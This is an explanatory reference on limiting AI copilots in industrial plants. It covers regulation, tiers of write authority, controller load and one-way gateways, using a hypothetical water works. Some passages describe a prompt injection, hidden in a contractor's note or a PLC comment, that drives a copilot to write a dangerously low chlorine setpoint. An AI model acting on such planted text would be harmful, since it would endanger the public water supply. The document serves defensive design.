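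None of this is settled. The European Commission notes in the general principles part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also published the drafts in May, before the new definition took effect. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. It adds that a disclaimer against high-risk uses won't protect a maker whose marketing encourages those uses. For example, a maker that advertised round-the-clock protection of water quality could hardly rely on small print that called the product an assistant.

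The duties also apply only from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Both dates are fixed, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). According to McCann FitzGerald, a critical-infrastructure system already in use before the December date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A private water company could therefore install an advisory copilot in 2026 and remain exempt for years. Adding a write function later might well count as a significant change, so the company should take legal advice before enabling one.

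Factories face a different gap. Ståhl and Romani report that the Omnibus took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can follow AI standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The rules for infrastructure may instead expand. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission is monitoring proposals to cover systems integral to reliability and continuity, which could include copilots that makers now describe as optimisation tools.

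In July 2025 the European Commission released for comment a draft Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice rules for medicines. In critical applications, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only static models that always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or language models in these applications, but could use them for less critical work if a qualified person took responsibility for checking the output. Even a copilot that only recommended a sterilising temperature would probably be excluded, because the restrictions depend on the type of model and the importance of the task. A medicine maker should check whether the final text keeps the exclusion.

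### A decision for the water works

Suppose a vendor offers to let the copilot adjust the chlorine setpoint at night, when one operator covers the whole site. The manager can decide in five steps whether to accept.

1. Write down what the works would gain if the copilot wrote the setpoint instead of recommending it. The PLC already corrects for ordinary changes in the water, so the gain is the time that an operator takes to respond to an unusual one.
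2. Check whether conventional automation could provide the same gain. A programmed rule for raising the base dose would deal with the storm, and engineers could test it once and leave it alone.
3. Work out the worst value the copilot could write and what would follow if nobody noticed. Here that is a very low setpoint, such as 0.1, with only an alarm between the under-dosed water and the town.
4. List everyone whose text the copilot reads. If outside contractors are on the list, assume that an attacker could choose the worst value and the worst night.
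5. Ask the maker in writing how it handles updates, what responsibility it accepts and what purpose it has declared for the product under the AI Act.

The second step almost decides this case, and the third removes most of the remaining doubt. The manager should keep the copilot advisory-only and have the engineers program the rule. If the works later found a benefit that conventional automation couldn't provide, it would need automatic protection against low chlorine before giving the copilot write access. Even then, the copilot should not be able to change the base dose.

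The manager should also apply the third step to the copilot's advice, because an operator who accepts a recommendation of 0.1 produces the same under-dosed water. The low-chlorine alarm should therefore run on the PLC and the supervisory system, independently of the copilot.

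## Sorting possible changes into tiers of write authority

Even with the copilot barred from changing the chlorine setpoint, the manager of the water works may get requests to let it change an alarm limit, a stored recipe or a comment in the PLC's program. The six tiers below are one way to sort such changes without starting afresh each time. The ordering is this reference's own and does not come from a standard.

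| Tier | What the copilot can change | How soon the process responds | How someone would notice an error | Whether it is reversible | Who normally authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Read | Nothing | Never | By checking the answer against the source data | Nothing to reverse | Operations manager, once |
| 1 Draft | Text, code or a proposed value outside the control system | When a person acts on it | The person using the draft spots it | Yes, by discarding it | Whoever enters the change |
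| 2 Edit an offline project | The project file | After the next download, perhaps weeks later | By compiling, testing or comparing versions | Yes, if someone kept the old version | Control engineer |
| 3 Write a bounded setpoint | A target value, within fixed limits | Minutes | Trends and alarms | The number at once, its effects perhaps never | Operator on shift |
| 4 Change tuning, modes or alarm limits | How a loop behaves, and when people hear about trouble | From seconds to months | Often only at the next disturbance | Yes, if someone recorded the old value | Operator for modes, control engineer for the rest |
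| 5 Download logic | The program that the PLC runs | At once, sometimes with a stop | By testing, and by comparing the PLC's program with the approved one | By another download, perhaps with another stop | Control engineer, with the operator's agreement |

The last column assumes a small works with operators on shift and one control engineer.

Tiers 3 and above rank changes by how many of the plant's defences they leave in place. A wrong setpoint leaves the limits on the trim, the alarms and an operator watching the trend. A tier 4 change can weaken those defences, and a download can remove any that depend on the PLC's program. Safety functions such as the independent high-chlorine shutdown are outside every tier, and a copilot should have no write access to them.

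A copilot limited to tiers 0 to 2 is advisory-only as long as only a person can download the project. Permission for one tier shouldn't include the lower tiers, because a control-room assistant that writes a setpoint doesn't need to edit the project file.

Working examples exist at several tiers. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a tier 0 assistant at two gas power plants. After a shutdown, it traces the protection signal back through the control logic and shows engineers which conditions could have caused it, but it cannot write to the control system. Judging by what their makers have published, Siemens' Eigen and Rockwell's Copilot belong in tier 2, while *TiaCommander* reaches tier 5 because it has a download function. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested tier 3 on a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber.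 Their agents changed setpoints through fixed checking software and brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. This result shows that the arrangement can work, but 14 runs on one plant are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### What the published scales rank

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the best-known version of the scale, a person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

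Suppose the copilot asks an operator to approve a setpoint of 1.1 and an engineer to approve a new PLC program, then carries out each request once the person agrees. Both requests are at level 5, even though the new PLC program can remove the limits on every number and the setpoint request only changes one number by a tenth.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. This describes a copilot better than a single level for the whole system does, since a copilot may collect and interpret the chlorine data unaided while leaving the decision to the operator. But the four functions don't distinguish changing a setpoint from changing a program. In the model, the consequences of a wrong action are a secondary criterion for choosing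 how much to automate, after the effects on human performance.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sets out five "notional" levels, in which consequences matter only at the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Level 0 means no AI. Level 1 covers uses that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. Level 2 covers recommendations that could affect them and that a person vets and carries out. At level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides without supervision. Advice to lower an alarm limit would therefore rank above a summary of last night's readings, which is sensible. But from level 2 upwards the levels differ only in how much the person does, so advice on a setpoint and advice on a new program again rank equally.

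In the process industries, ARC Advisory Group publishes a scale from 0 to 5 that rates a plant or part of one. A loop that holds a setpoint, like the chlorine loop, is at level 2. At level 4, the automation might detect that a pump is about to fail, switch to the standby and notify people, who then repair the first pump. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, refined the upper levels for WIB and NAMUR, two associations of process-plant operators. In its example, a chemical plant rises from level 2 to level 3 by adding predictive control.

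These ratings are a poor guide to a copilot's permissions. The water works could give a copilot the right to download programs and remain at level 2, because the chlorine loop would run as before until the copilot used that right. The ratings also depend on who gives them. ACHEMA's *From control loop to learning system* reports that most participants at a NAMUR conference in November 2025 placed themselves at level 2, while 400 energy and chemical executives surveyed by Schneider Electric gave their organisations an average rating of 3.52 out of 5. The two groups may have used different definitions.

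Papers on AI agents differ in how they relate autonomy to permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch and switch the agent off. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also has five levels but defines them separately from permission, so an agent may have permission to take part in an action and still need a person's approval to complete it. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026), a study of cloud computing, argues that a model's authority depends on the rights it receives and the classes of action they cover, which labels such as "autonomous" don't capture.

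A plant needs to record the tier, which shows what a change touches, and should have a separate entry for whether the copilot proposes the change, makes it after approval or makes it alone. "Tier 3, after approval" is a different permission from both "tier 3, alone" and "tier 5, after approval".

### Eleven changes at the water works

| Change | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up last night's residual | 0 | Changes nothing |
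| Write a note proposing a base dose of 1.6 mg/L | 1 | A person has to enter it |
| Lower the trim ceiling to 1.3 in the project file | 2 | The PLC keeps the old ceiling until a download |
| Correct a comment in the PLC's program | 2, or 5 if the copilot also downloads it | The route matters more than the content |
| Raise the residual setpoint from 1.0 to 1.1 mg/L | 3 | The loop and its limits still work |
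| Change the tank-level setpoint, which drives the flow | 3 or 4 | Depends on the loops it feeds |
| Raise the base dose from 1.4 to 1.6 mg/L | 4 | Alters how the PLC calculates the feed |
| Make the trim react faster | 4 | Tuning |
| Switch the chlorine valve from automatic to manual | 4 | Stops the correction |
| Lower the low-residual alarm from 0.5 to 0.3 mg/L | 4 | Delays or prevents a warning |
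| Load a stored recipe for storms | Highest tier among its contents | One command writes several values |

Although operators adjust the base dose routinely, it is closer to a tuning constant than to a setpoint, because the trim can correct a mistake in it only within a narrow range.

Changing an alarm limit has no effect on the water, so a mistake could go unnoticed for months, until the residual next falls below the old limit and no alarm sounds. At this works the low alarm is also the only automatic warning of under-dosed water, so a careless change to it is worse than most setpoint errors.

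Switching the valve to manual has no immediate effect either. The valve stays where it is, passing 700 grams of chlorine an hour. If morning demand then raises the flow from 500 to 700 cubic metres an hour, the same chlorine has to treat more water, so the dose falls to 1.0 mg/L and the residual to 0.6 mg/L, just above the alarm limit. Manual mode also lets someone write the valve position directly, so permission to switch modes can bring permission to move the valve.

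A bad tuning constant can go unnoticed while the river is steady. If the trim reacts too fast, it keeps adding chlorine for ten minutes before the analyser registers the first addition. It then overshoots, cuts back too far and repeats the cycle.

The tank level setpoint feeds another loop. Suppose the copilot lowers it and the level controller responds by halving the flow to 250 cubic metres an hour. Water now takes 20 minutes to travel from the chlorine valve to the analyser, and a trim tuned for a ten-minute delay may start to oscillate, although nobody has touched the chlorine controls. Joo and Kim recorded a similar chain at their test plant, where the chilled-water setpoint drives the water temperature, then the supply-air temperature, then the chamber temperature. A setpoint like this belongs in tier 3 only if engineers have checked that every loop it feeds behaves properly at both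 ends of the permitted range; otherwise it belongs in tier 4.

A recipe is a stored set of values that an operator loads with one command. If the storm recipe sets the residual to 1.2 mg/L and the base dose to 1.8, the base dose puts the whole recipe in tier 4. Editing a stored recipe should have the same tier as loading it, because an operator who selects "storm" at three in the morning is unlikely to check the values first. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that writes recipes for a coating machine. The agent's access key carries a permission tier, and the control software checks each command against that tier. The paper does not claim that this would withstand a deliberate attack.

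Comments in code don't affect what the PLC does, but engineers rely on them. If the copilot wrongly labels the trim ceiling as a temporary setting, an engineer may later remove the ceiling. A comment can also carry a prompt injection, since another copilot may read it. A person should therefore review comments along with the rest of a tier 2 edit.

### Where the tiers mislead

A small setpoint change can do more harm than a trivial edit to the program. Suppose the water loses 0.7 mg/L of chlorine on its way to the farthest streets. Lowering the setpoint from 1.0 to 0.8 mg/L then cuts the chlorine reaching those streets from 0.3 to 0.1 mg/L. The write may be within its limits, and no alarm sounds at the treatment plant. Downloading a program to correct a misspelled comment is two tiers higher, but it has no effect on the water if the PLC accepts the download without stopping.

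In this case, a change's tier can be raised because of expected harm but never lowered because the edit looks trivial. For each setpoint, engineers should work out the worst permitted value and how long it could last before anyone noticed. The answer may differ for increases and decreases. At the water works, increases in the residual setpoint could stay in tier 3, because the high alarm and the shutdown protect against them, while decreases would move to tier 4. The spelling correction stays in tier 5 because a download can also deliver other unfinished edits in the project.

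*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to testing industrial advice, with example profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. A proposed action must pass separate checks on evidence, authority and physical consequences, and a good result on one cannot make up for failing another. The plant's profile sets the test's time horizon, so a model can't pass by ignoring delayed effects. Authority can shrink when the evidence deteriorates, but it never grows because of model output stating a need for more. For instance, a copilot should drop from tier 3 to tier 1 if a chlorine analyser fails.

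Several permitted writes can also add up to a forbidden change. If the only limit is 0.1 mg/L per write, seven writes can lower the residual setpoint from 1.0 to 0.3 mg/L. The checking software that Joo and Kim used therefore limits the hourly and cumulative change as well as the size of each step, and requires a wait between changes.

Limits on single values don't catch harmful combinations of changes. Suppose a copilot with tier 4 permission lowers the low-residual alarm to 0.3 mg/L because the alarm keeps sounding, and an hour later switches the chlorine valve to manual so that a technician can work on the analyser. Either change might be acceptable alone. Then a storm raises the water's chlorine demand to 1.0 mg/L. The automatic trim would have raised the dose to hold the residual at 1.0 mg/L, but with the valve in manual the dose stays at 1.4 mg/L and the residual falls to 0.4 mg/L without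 triggering the alarm.

Checking software should assess each write by comparing the plant state it would produce with the last state a person approved. Engineers list the forbidden states, such as "chlorine valve in manual and low alarm below 0.5", and the software refuses any write that would put the plant in one. It must also count changes made by operators and other software, since the plant can reach a forbidden state regardless of who makes the last change.

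If the plant often needs the same combination of changes, engineers can write it as a fixed sequence and test it. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) calls such a sequence a playbook and gives write permission to the playbook instead of the agent. The copilot may then request "prepare for analyser maintenance" but cannot choose the individual writes. The playbook should check the plant's state before it starts, because a sequence that engineers tested with the alarm set at 0.5 may be unsafe if someone has since lowered that setting.

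## Reading data from old controllers without disturbing them

A copilot at tier 0 changes no values in the plant, but it can still disturb the process if it reads directly from a controller. Answering a request takes processor time, and many controllers run the control program on the same processor. Duggan (2005), in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, notes that control systems stay in service much longer than office computers. Their processors are therefore typically generations out of date and easy to overload.

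### How reading can slow or stop a controller

In each cycle, a PLC reads its inputs, runs its program, handles communication and sets its outputs. *A Secure Dual-MCU Architecture for Robust Communication of IIoT Devices* (2019) gives the cycle time as the sum of these four steps, so more communication lengthens the cycle unless something limits it.

Siemens builds a limit into its S7-1500 controllers. According to Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), communication can take up to 50 per cent of the processor's time by default. The longest resulting cycle is:

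cycle under load = cycle without communication ÷ (1 − share allowed for communication)

If communication's share is set to 50 per cent, the cycle can double, and at 20 per cent it can grow by a quarter. A program that normally takes 80 milliseconds could take 160 at the higher setting, which exceeds the controller's default maximum of 150. The controller then runs an error routine, or stops if engineers haven't loaded one. It also stops if the routine is loaded but the cycle is still unfinished after another 150 milliseconds. Lowering the share to 20 per cent would keep the cycle to 100 milliseconds, but Siemens recommends the default share where possible, and a lower one can slow replies. Engineers can also move urgent parts of the program into a routine that has priority over communication.

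A stopped PLC is serious for both the chlorine loop and a bottling line, but an extra 80 milliseconds matters only on the bottling line. Each chlorine correction takes ten minutes to show its effect, so the delay makes no difference there. On a bottling line that fills at half a litre a second, a valve that closes 80 milliseconds late adds 40 millilitres to the bottle.

Frequent polling can also delay a controller's replies to the supervisory system and other PLCs if requests arrive faster than it can answer them. *ICSSIM* (2022) describes a simulated plant in which a PLC normally replied to the other PLCs within 50 milliseconds. During a deliberate flood of traffic, some replies took more than 200 milliseconds, and the other PLCs missed them.

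A controller also accepts only a limited number of connections at once. Suppose the PLC at the water works accepts eight and the plant's own software uses five. A copilot that opens a connection for each question and never closes it will soon use up the other three. An engineer then can't connect from a laptop, even though the PLC is working normally.

In broad browsing, a copilot doesn't have a value's location, so it reads through everything the controller exposes. If a PLC holds 10,000 values and the copilot reads them one at a time at 100 requests a second, the search takes 100 seconds.

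Some requests cause trouble even when the load is light. Duggan explains that programming faults in special-purpose equipment can go unnoticed in regular use and appear only when a scanning tool sends a wider range of traffic. He puts the network software of most supervisory and control systems in this category. A request for too many values, or for a function the controller doesn't support, may therefore crash it.

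| Cause | What an operator sees | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Longer program cycles | Often nothing on the screen; uneven timing on fast equipment; at worst, a stopped controller | Cycle-time statistics in the engineering software |
| Polling load | Values that freeze and then jump; commands that take effect late | Number of clients and requests per second |
| Exhausted connections | One program cannot connect while the process runs normally | The controller's list of open connections |
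| Broad browsing | Screens that slow down for a minute or two and then recover | Whether someone had just asked the copilot a question |
| Malformed or unsupported requests | A controller that stops answering until someone restarts it, or equipment that moves unexpectedly | The last request before the failure |

### Incidents and laboratory tests

Duggan describes two accidents during ping sweeps, in which a tool sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices reply. In one, a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung 180 degrees. The only person in the room was out of its reach. In the other, a sweep to compile an inventory froze a system that controlled computer chip production, which destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third incident, consultants testing the security of a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the supervisory system,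 which locked up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

NIST still lists all three incidents in the 2023 revision of its guide and cites Duggan's Sandia report for them. Neither source names the sites or gives dates, so we know only that the incidents happened before the Sandia report of March 2005. They show that ordinary network traffic can have physical effects, but not how often it does.

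The evidence for the shutdown of Unit 3 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the US is much better. According to the NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007), the reactor lost both recirculation pumps on 19 August 2006. This left it with high power and low water flow, a condition in which it could become unstable. Operators shut it down by hand, as their procedures required. The controllers of the pumps' variable-speed drives had stopped responding. A water-treatment PLC had failed at the same time, and all these devices shared one network.

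The plant's owner identified excessive network traffic as the root cause of the drive failure. Its tests confirmed that the drive controllers failed at traffic levels that the plant's 10-megabit network could carry, but it never established where the traffic came from. The Register (2007) reported that the PLC appeared to have flooded the network, but the PLC's maker told the owner that the traffic had probably made the PLC fail too. The owner disconnected the drives from the network before restarting the reactor, then installed firewalls to limit traffic to the vulnerable controllers. The NRC notes that only equipment outside the safety systems stopped responding, but that the event put an unnecessary demand on those systems.

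Niedermaier, Malchow and colleagues (2018), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, flooded 16 devices from six makers with traffic and measured their electrical outputs. The traffic disturbed all but one, and three completely lost control of any connected process. These were deliberate attacks, with far more traffic than a copilot would normally send, but two other results are more relevant to copilots. Ordinary scanning tools measurably changed the cycle time of a susceptible Wago controller, and heavy traffic in Siemens's own protocol made the cycle times of a Siemens controller more variable. The Siemens controller had passed a commercial robustness test, but that test tolerates a deviation of 4 per cent (40 milliseconds) on a one-second output cycle, so it can miss small changes.

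Owners may not get a fix from the maker. CISA's *PLC Cycle Time Influences (Update A)* (2019) treats the effect of high network load on cycle time as a vulnerability and lists products from five makers. But Niedermaier and colleagues report that many makers don't consider it a security problem.

These incidents and tests are relevant to copilots because a controller's response depends on the traffic it receives, whether a scanner or a copilot sends it. None of them involved a copilot, and Browns Ferry and the accidents in Duggan's report happened long before such products existed.

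### What a copilot adds to the load

A supervisory system sends nearly the same requests all day, so engineers can measure the load once and plan for it. A copilot's requests depend on what the operator asks. "What is the residual?" requires reading one value, but "Is anything unusual?" could lead the copilot to read every value in the PLC. Operators are likely to ask more questions during a disturbance, when they most need their own screens to update promptly.

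Suppose the PLC at the water works holds 500 values the copilot needs and returns 20 per request. Reading them all takes 25 requests, so a copilot that polls every second sends 25 requests a second. Five copilots, or five agents working on parts of one question, send 125 a second. If the PLC can handle only 100 a second beyond its normal work, four copilots use up its spare capacity and the fifth overloads it.

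If each copilot waits for a reply before sending its next request, the overload limits itself, and a full set of values takes 1.25 seconds instead of one. But if the copilots keep sending on schedule, the queue grows by 25 requests every second. After eight seconds, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes two seconds to answer. If the copilots' software times out after two seconds and retries, the load could approach 250 requests a second. A model may also respond to a failed request by trying a broader one.

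The varying load can also interfere with security monitoring. Inst Tools, an instrumentation website, explains that cycle times are normally fairly constant, so a change is a good sign that the program has changed. If the cycle time changes whenever someone asks the copilot a question, engineers may learn to ignore that warning.

### Reducing the load

The best remedy is to keep the copilot away from the controller. The historian already collects data from the PLC, so the copilot can query the historian without adding load to the PLC. A replica of the historian is better still, because large queries to it can't slow the historian that the operators use. The plant can send data to the replica through a one-way link. Another option is to copy traffic that already passes over the network, as *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) recommends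 for security monitoring, though this captures only values that other software has requested. For listing the devices on the network, Duggan's alternatives to a ping sweep include reading the address tables in the network switches and tracing the cables.

Some questions need values that the historian doesn't store or stores too rarely. For these, the plant can install one shared collector, a program that polls the PLC, keeps the latest values and supplies them to all the copilots. With five copilots, the PLC then receives 25 requests a second instead of 125. At the water works, polling every 30 seconds would be enough for most questions about chlorine and would bring the load below one request a second.

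The collector should have a fixed list of queries that engineers write and test. A copilot can request "chlorine residual" by name but cannot send an address of its own, and an engineer has to add any value that isn't on the list. This prevents the copilot from browsing broadly and keeps its made-up requests from reaching the PLC.

A rate cap protects the PLC from faults in the collector, such as endless retries. The water works might allow 50 requests a second, half of the spare capacity, and enforce the cap in a device in front of the PLC, much as Browns Ferry did with its firewalls. Some Wago controllers can limit incoming traffic themselves, but Niedermaier and colleagues found that this worked only partially. The collector also needs a cap on requests from each copilot. Once a copilot reaches it, the collector should return the last stored value and its timestamp, because an error message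 may cause the copilot to try again.

The cap should apply to requests as well as bandwidth. In a fictional example about generator maintenance, CISA requires data collection to stay within 80 per cent of network bandwidth. That limit would not protect the PLC here. If a request and its reply take about 200 bytes, 125 requests a second use only 2 per cent of a 10-megabit network but still exceed what the PLC can handle.

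Before connecting the collector to the live PLC, engineers should test it on a spare of the same model with the same firmware and control program. Niedermaier and colleagues ran each tool for ten minutes and measured the cycle time before, during and after, which also shows whether a controller recovers. To find the PLC's real spare capacity, engineers can raise the request rate until the cycle time or the replies change. They should also send some unsupported requests and open more connections than the PLC accepts. For the first live connection, they can follow Duggan's advice on security tests by telling the operators and having people present who can run the process by hand.

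### Stale and averaged data

With these remedies, the copilot receives plant data late or in less detail. Suppose the replica updates every 15 minutes and the residual drops to 0.4 mg/L just after an update. If an operator asks about it ten minutes later, the copilot may still report 1.0 mg/L. The low alarm will have sounded by then, but the copilot's answer could persuade the operator that the analyser is faulty.

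Averages can hide the same drop permanently. If the residual is 0.4 mg/L for ten minutes, below the alarm limit of 0.5, and 1.0 for the rest of the hour, the hourly average is 0.9. A copilot that sees only hourly averages would find nothing wrong. The historian should store the lowest and highest readings along with the average, or keep the original readings long enough to investigate an incident.

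Each value should reach the copilot with its measurement time and a label showing whether it is a single reading or an average. The application around the model can then display "1.0 mg/L at 03:00" and avoid presenting an old reading as current. The application also needs a signal when the collector loses contact with the PLC, because otherwise the last stored value can look like a steady process.

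How old a reading can be depends on its use. A 15-minute delay doesn't matter for investigating last night's dip. Advice on the current setpoint needs recent values, but only a few of them. The residual, flow, valve position and base dose fit in one request, so the collector could read them every second using only 1 per cent of the PLC's spare capacity.

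## Enforcing read-only access with one-way gateways and network zones

A copilot that queries a replica of the historian puts no load on the PLC, but it may still be able to send the PLC a command, depending on how its read-only access is enforced.

| What makes the copilot read-only | At the water works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | The prompt forbids setpoint changes | A model error or a prompt injection |
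| A software setting | The copilot has no write function, and its account has no write permission | An update, a wrong setting, a borrowed account or a software flaw |
| A network rule | A firewall blocks traffic from the copilot's server to the PLC | A mistaken rule, a flaw in the firewall or a write inside permitted traffic |
| Physics | The only link out of the plant network cannot carry a signal back | Any other route into the plant |

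A copilot instructed not to write to a controller can still do so. A software setting removes that ability, but only if it covers every account and connection the copilot can use. The controller itself may offer no further protection. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that laboratory controllers with writing deliberately enabled nearly always accepted a write if they answered a read.

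Owners of industrial control systems often intend remote access for monitoring only, but CISA warns in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) that they cannot enforce this without software that controls which accounts may make changes. Zero trust means checking each access request, wherever it comes from, on the assumption that an attacker is already inside.

A common network rule allows only the plant to open connections. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, recommends this for all plant connections because it leaves no open port for outsiders to try. But once a connection is open, data can usually flow both ways. If a program at the water works connects to a copilot in the cloud and acts on the replies, a reply can change the setpoint. "Outbound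 only" may therefore describe only which side opens the connection, so an owner should ask whether data can come back.

### How a one-way gateway works

A one-way gateway consists of two boxes joined by a fibre-optic cable. *Unidirectional Security Gateways*, a 2013 conference paper by Ginter, explains that the box on the plant side has a light transmitter but no receiver, and the box on the far side has a receiver but no transmitter. Ginter worked for Waterfall Security, which makes these gateways, but anyone can check the principle by inspecting the hardware. Even an attacker who controlled every computer in the office could not send a signal back through the cable.

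Most software can't work over such a link unaided, because a program that wants last night's residual has to send a question to the historian. The gateway's software gets around this by copying the historian to the far side:

1. A program on the plant network queries the historian for new readings, as any other client would.
2. It passes the readings to the transmitting box, which sends them along the fibre.
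3. A program on the far side takes them from the receiving box and inserts them into a second historian.
4. The copilot queries the second historian, and its questions never reach the plant.

A PLC has no database to copy, so the software imitates the device. In Ginter's example, the plant-side program reads all the values from a controller, and the far-side program stores them and answers queries as if it were that controller. OPSWAT, another maker, lists OPC UA among the standards its gateway supports, so a copilot built for OPC UA might need little change. The owner should set the imitation server to refuse writes. Otherwise, the copilot might report that it had changed the setpoint to 1.2 mg/L when it had changed only the stored copy.

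A one-way gateway enforces read-only access only if it is installed to let data out of the control network and nothing in. Military networks use similar hardware, usually called data diodes, in the opposite direction, to let information into a secret network and nothing out. A gateway installed that way at the water works would block the outgoing chlorine data and let commands in.

In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a data diode from ordinary network parts for about $70. The receiving part still contained a transmitter, which they covered with electrical tape. This was enough for their experiment, but in a plant someone could remove the tape and connect a second fibre. A purpose-built receiving box prevents this because it has no transmitter.

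Buyers also need to check that the product contains one-way hardware. NIST's glossary definition of *unidirectional gateway* requires hardware that is physically unable to send information back, but Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways Guide* (2025) warns that some vendors use the name for software-only products. Waterfall has an obvious interest in saying so, but a buyer can find out by asking which component makes return traffic impossible.

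### Missing readings

On an ordinary network, the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. Across a one-way gateway, the sender gets no confirmation of what arrived. Ginter notes that the plant side can't even detect whether the receiving box is switched on. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes software that maintains the plant-side half of a two-way exchange, so the historian's software may register a normal connection even when readings are being lost.

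Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their diode to find out why packets, the small units in which networks carry data, went missing. In 99.99 per cent of cases, the receiving program had processed incoming packets too slowly. Losses often came in clusters, and sending more slowly sometimes made the losses worse. With netcat, a simple program with no protection against loss, 93.89 per cent of transfers succeeded. At that rate, a plant that sent one file an hour would lose about three files every two days, though the rate for small files of chlorine readings could be different.

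Better software can nearly eliminate data loss. Some programs send everything more than once, and others add extra data that lets the receiver rebuild lost packets. Story and den Besten found reliable settings for two programs that had been unreliable by default, so engineers should test the software with their own data before trusting the copy.

Suppose the residual at the water works falls to 0.4 mg/L from 03:00 to 03:10, and the readings from those ten minutes are missing from the copy. The copy then holds readings of 1.0 mg/L on both sides of the gap, and a chart may connect them with a straight line. When asked about that night, the copilot reports that nothing happened.

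The plant-side program can number its records so that the far side can detect and mark any gaps. The far side can't request missing records through a one-way gateway, so the plant side should resend the past day's readings on a schedule. It should also send a short message every minute, even when nothing has changed, so that the far side can detect a dead link. An alarm about a gap will sound on the far side, so someone there has to telephone the plant.

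### Firewalls, buffer networks and zones

A firewall also separates the plant from the office, but by checking traffic against rules. NCSC notes that some firewalls can inspect the commands inside the traffic, which lets an owner allow reads and block writes. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, and then anyone who takes over the firewall can read or alter it. Story and den Besten point out that an attacker can use a software flaw to change a firewall's rules. An engineer can have the same effect by adding a temporary rule and forgetting to remove it.

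Firewalls need no copied servers and, unlike one-way gateways, can let an approved write through. For a copilot that must only read, the ability to pass writes has no benefit and leaves more that can go wrong.

A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, is a separate network between the plant and the office, which exchange data through servers in the buffer instead of connecting directly. A buffer works well with a one-way gateway. NCSC recommends copying the historian into the buffer by one-way transfer and having office systems query the copy through an interface that checks their identity. If only firewalls protected the buffer, an attacker who took over the copy could try to exploit any connection from it into the plant.

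IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control, provides a way to plan all this. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. The water works could have five zones:

| Zone | Equipment | Conduits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | High-chlorine shutdown | None to the copilot |
| Control | PLC, supervisory system, historian | One-way gateway to the buffer |
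| Engineering | Engineering workstation | Firewall to the control zone |
| Buffer | Copy of the historian | Firewall to the office |
| Office | Copilot, maintenance system | Firewall to the buffer |

The table makes requests for new access easier to judge. If the copilot's maker asks for "just an OPC UA connection" to the PLC, the manager can see that it would create a new conduit from the office to the control zone and bypass the gateway. Separating the engineering workstation takes some work at a small plant, but it is worthwhile because the workstation can reprogram the PLC.

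Official guidance increasingly favours this design. CISA and its partners recommended in their 2025 guidance on AI that plants push data out and route any new connection for AI through their existing buffer network or another approved entry point. In its zero-trust guidance, CISA describes traffic from industrial networks as primarily one-way, with plants pushing data out and minimizing inbound connections.

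NCSC advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over plant equipment, which would cover a copilot that analyses chlorine readings. It presents its principles as goals, not minimum requirements, and suggests considering hardware controls for high-threat or high-risk sites, so a small water works with a good firewall would not be ignoring the guidance.

### A copilot query at the water works

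An operator works at the supervisory system in the control zone, but the copilot is in the office zone. To reach it, the operator needs a second computer on the desk with no connection to the plant network. At 03:20 the operator uses that computer to ask the copilot why the residual dipped.

The copilot's application sends a "read_history" request to the historian's copy in the buffer, so no message enters the plant network. The PLC's readings reach the historian every 30 seconds, and the gateway copies them every minute, so the copy is at most about a minute and a half old. The copy returns the residual, flow and valve position since 02:30. The copilot replies that the residual fell to 0.4 mg/L after the water's chlorine demand rose and the trim reached its ceiling.

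Now suppose a contractor's maintenance note contains a prompt injection, and the model requests "write_setpoint" with a value of 0.1. Assume also that every software protection has failed, because someone left the function on the list and the application holds a valid password for the PLC. The application sends the command, but it can get no further than the receiving box, which has no transmitter, so the setpoint stays at 1.0 mg/L.

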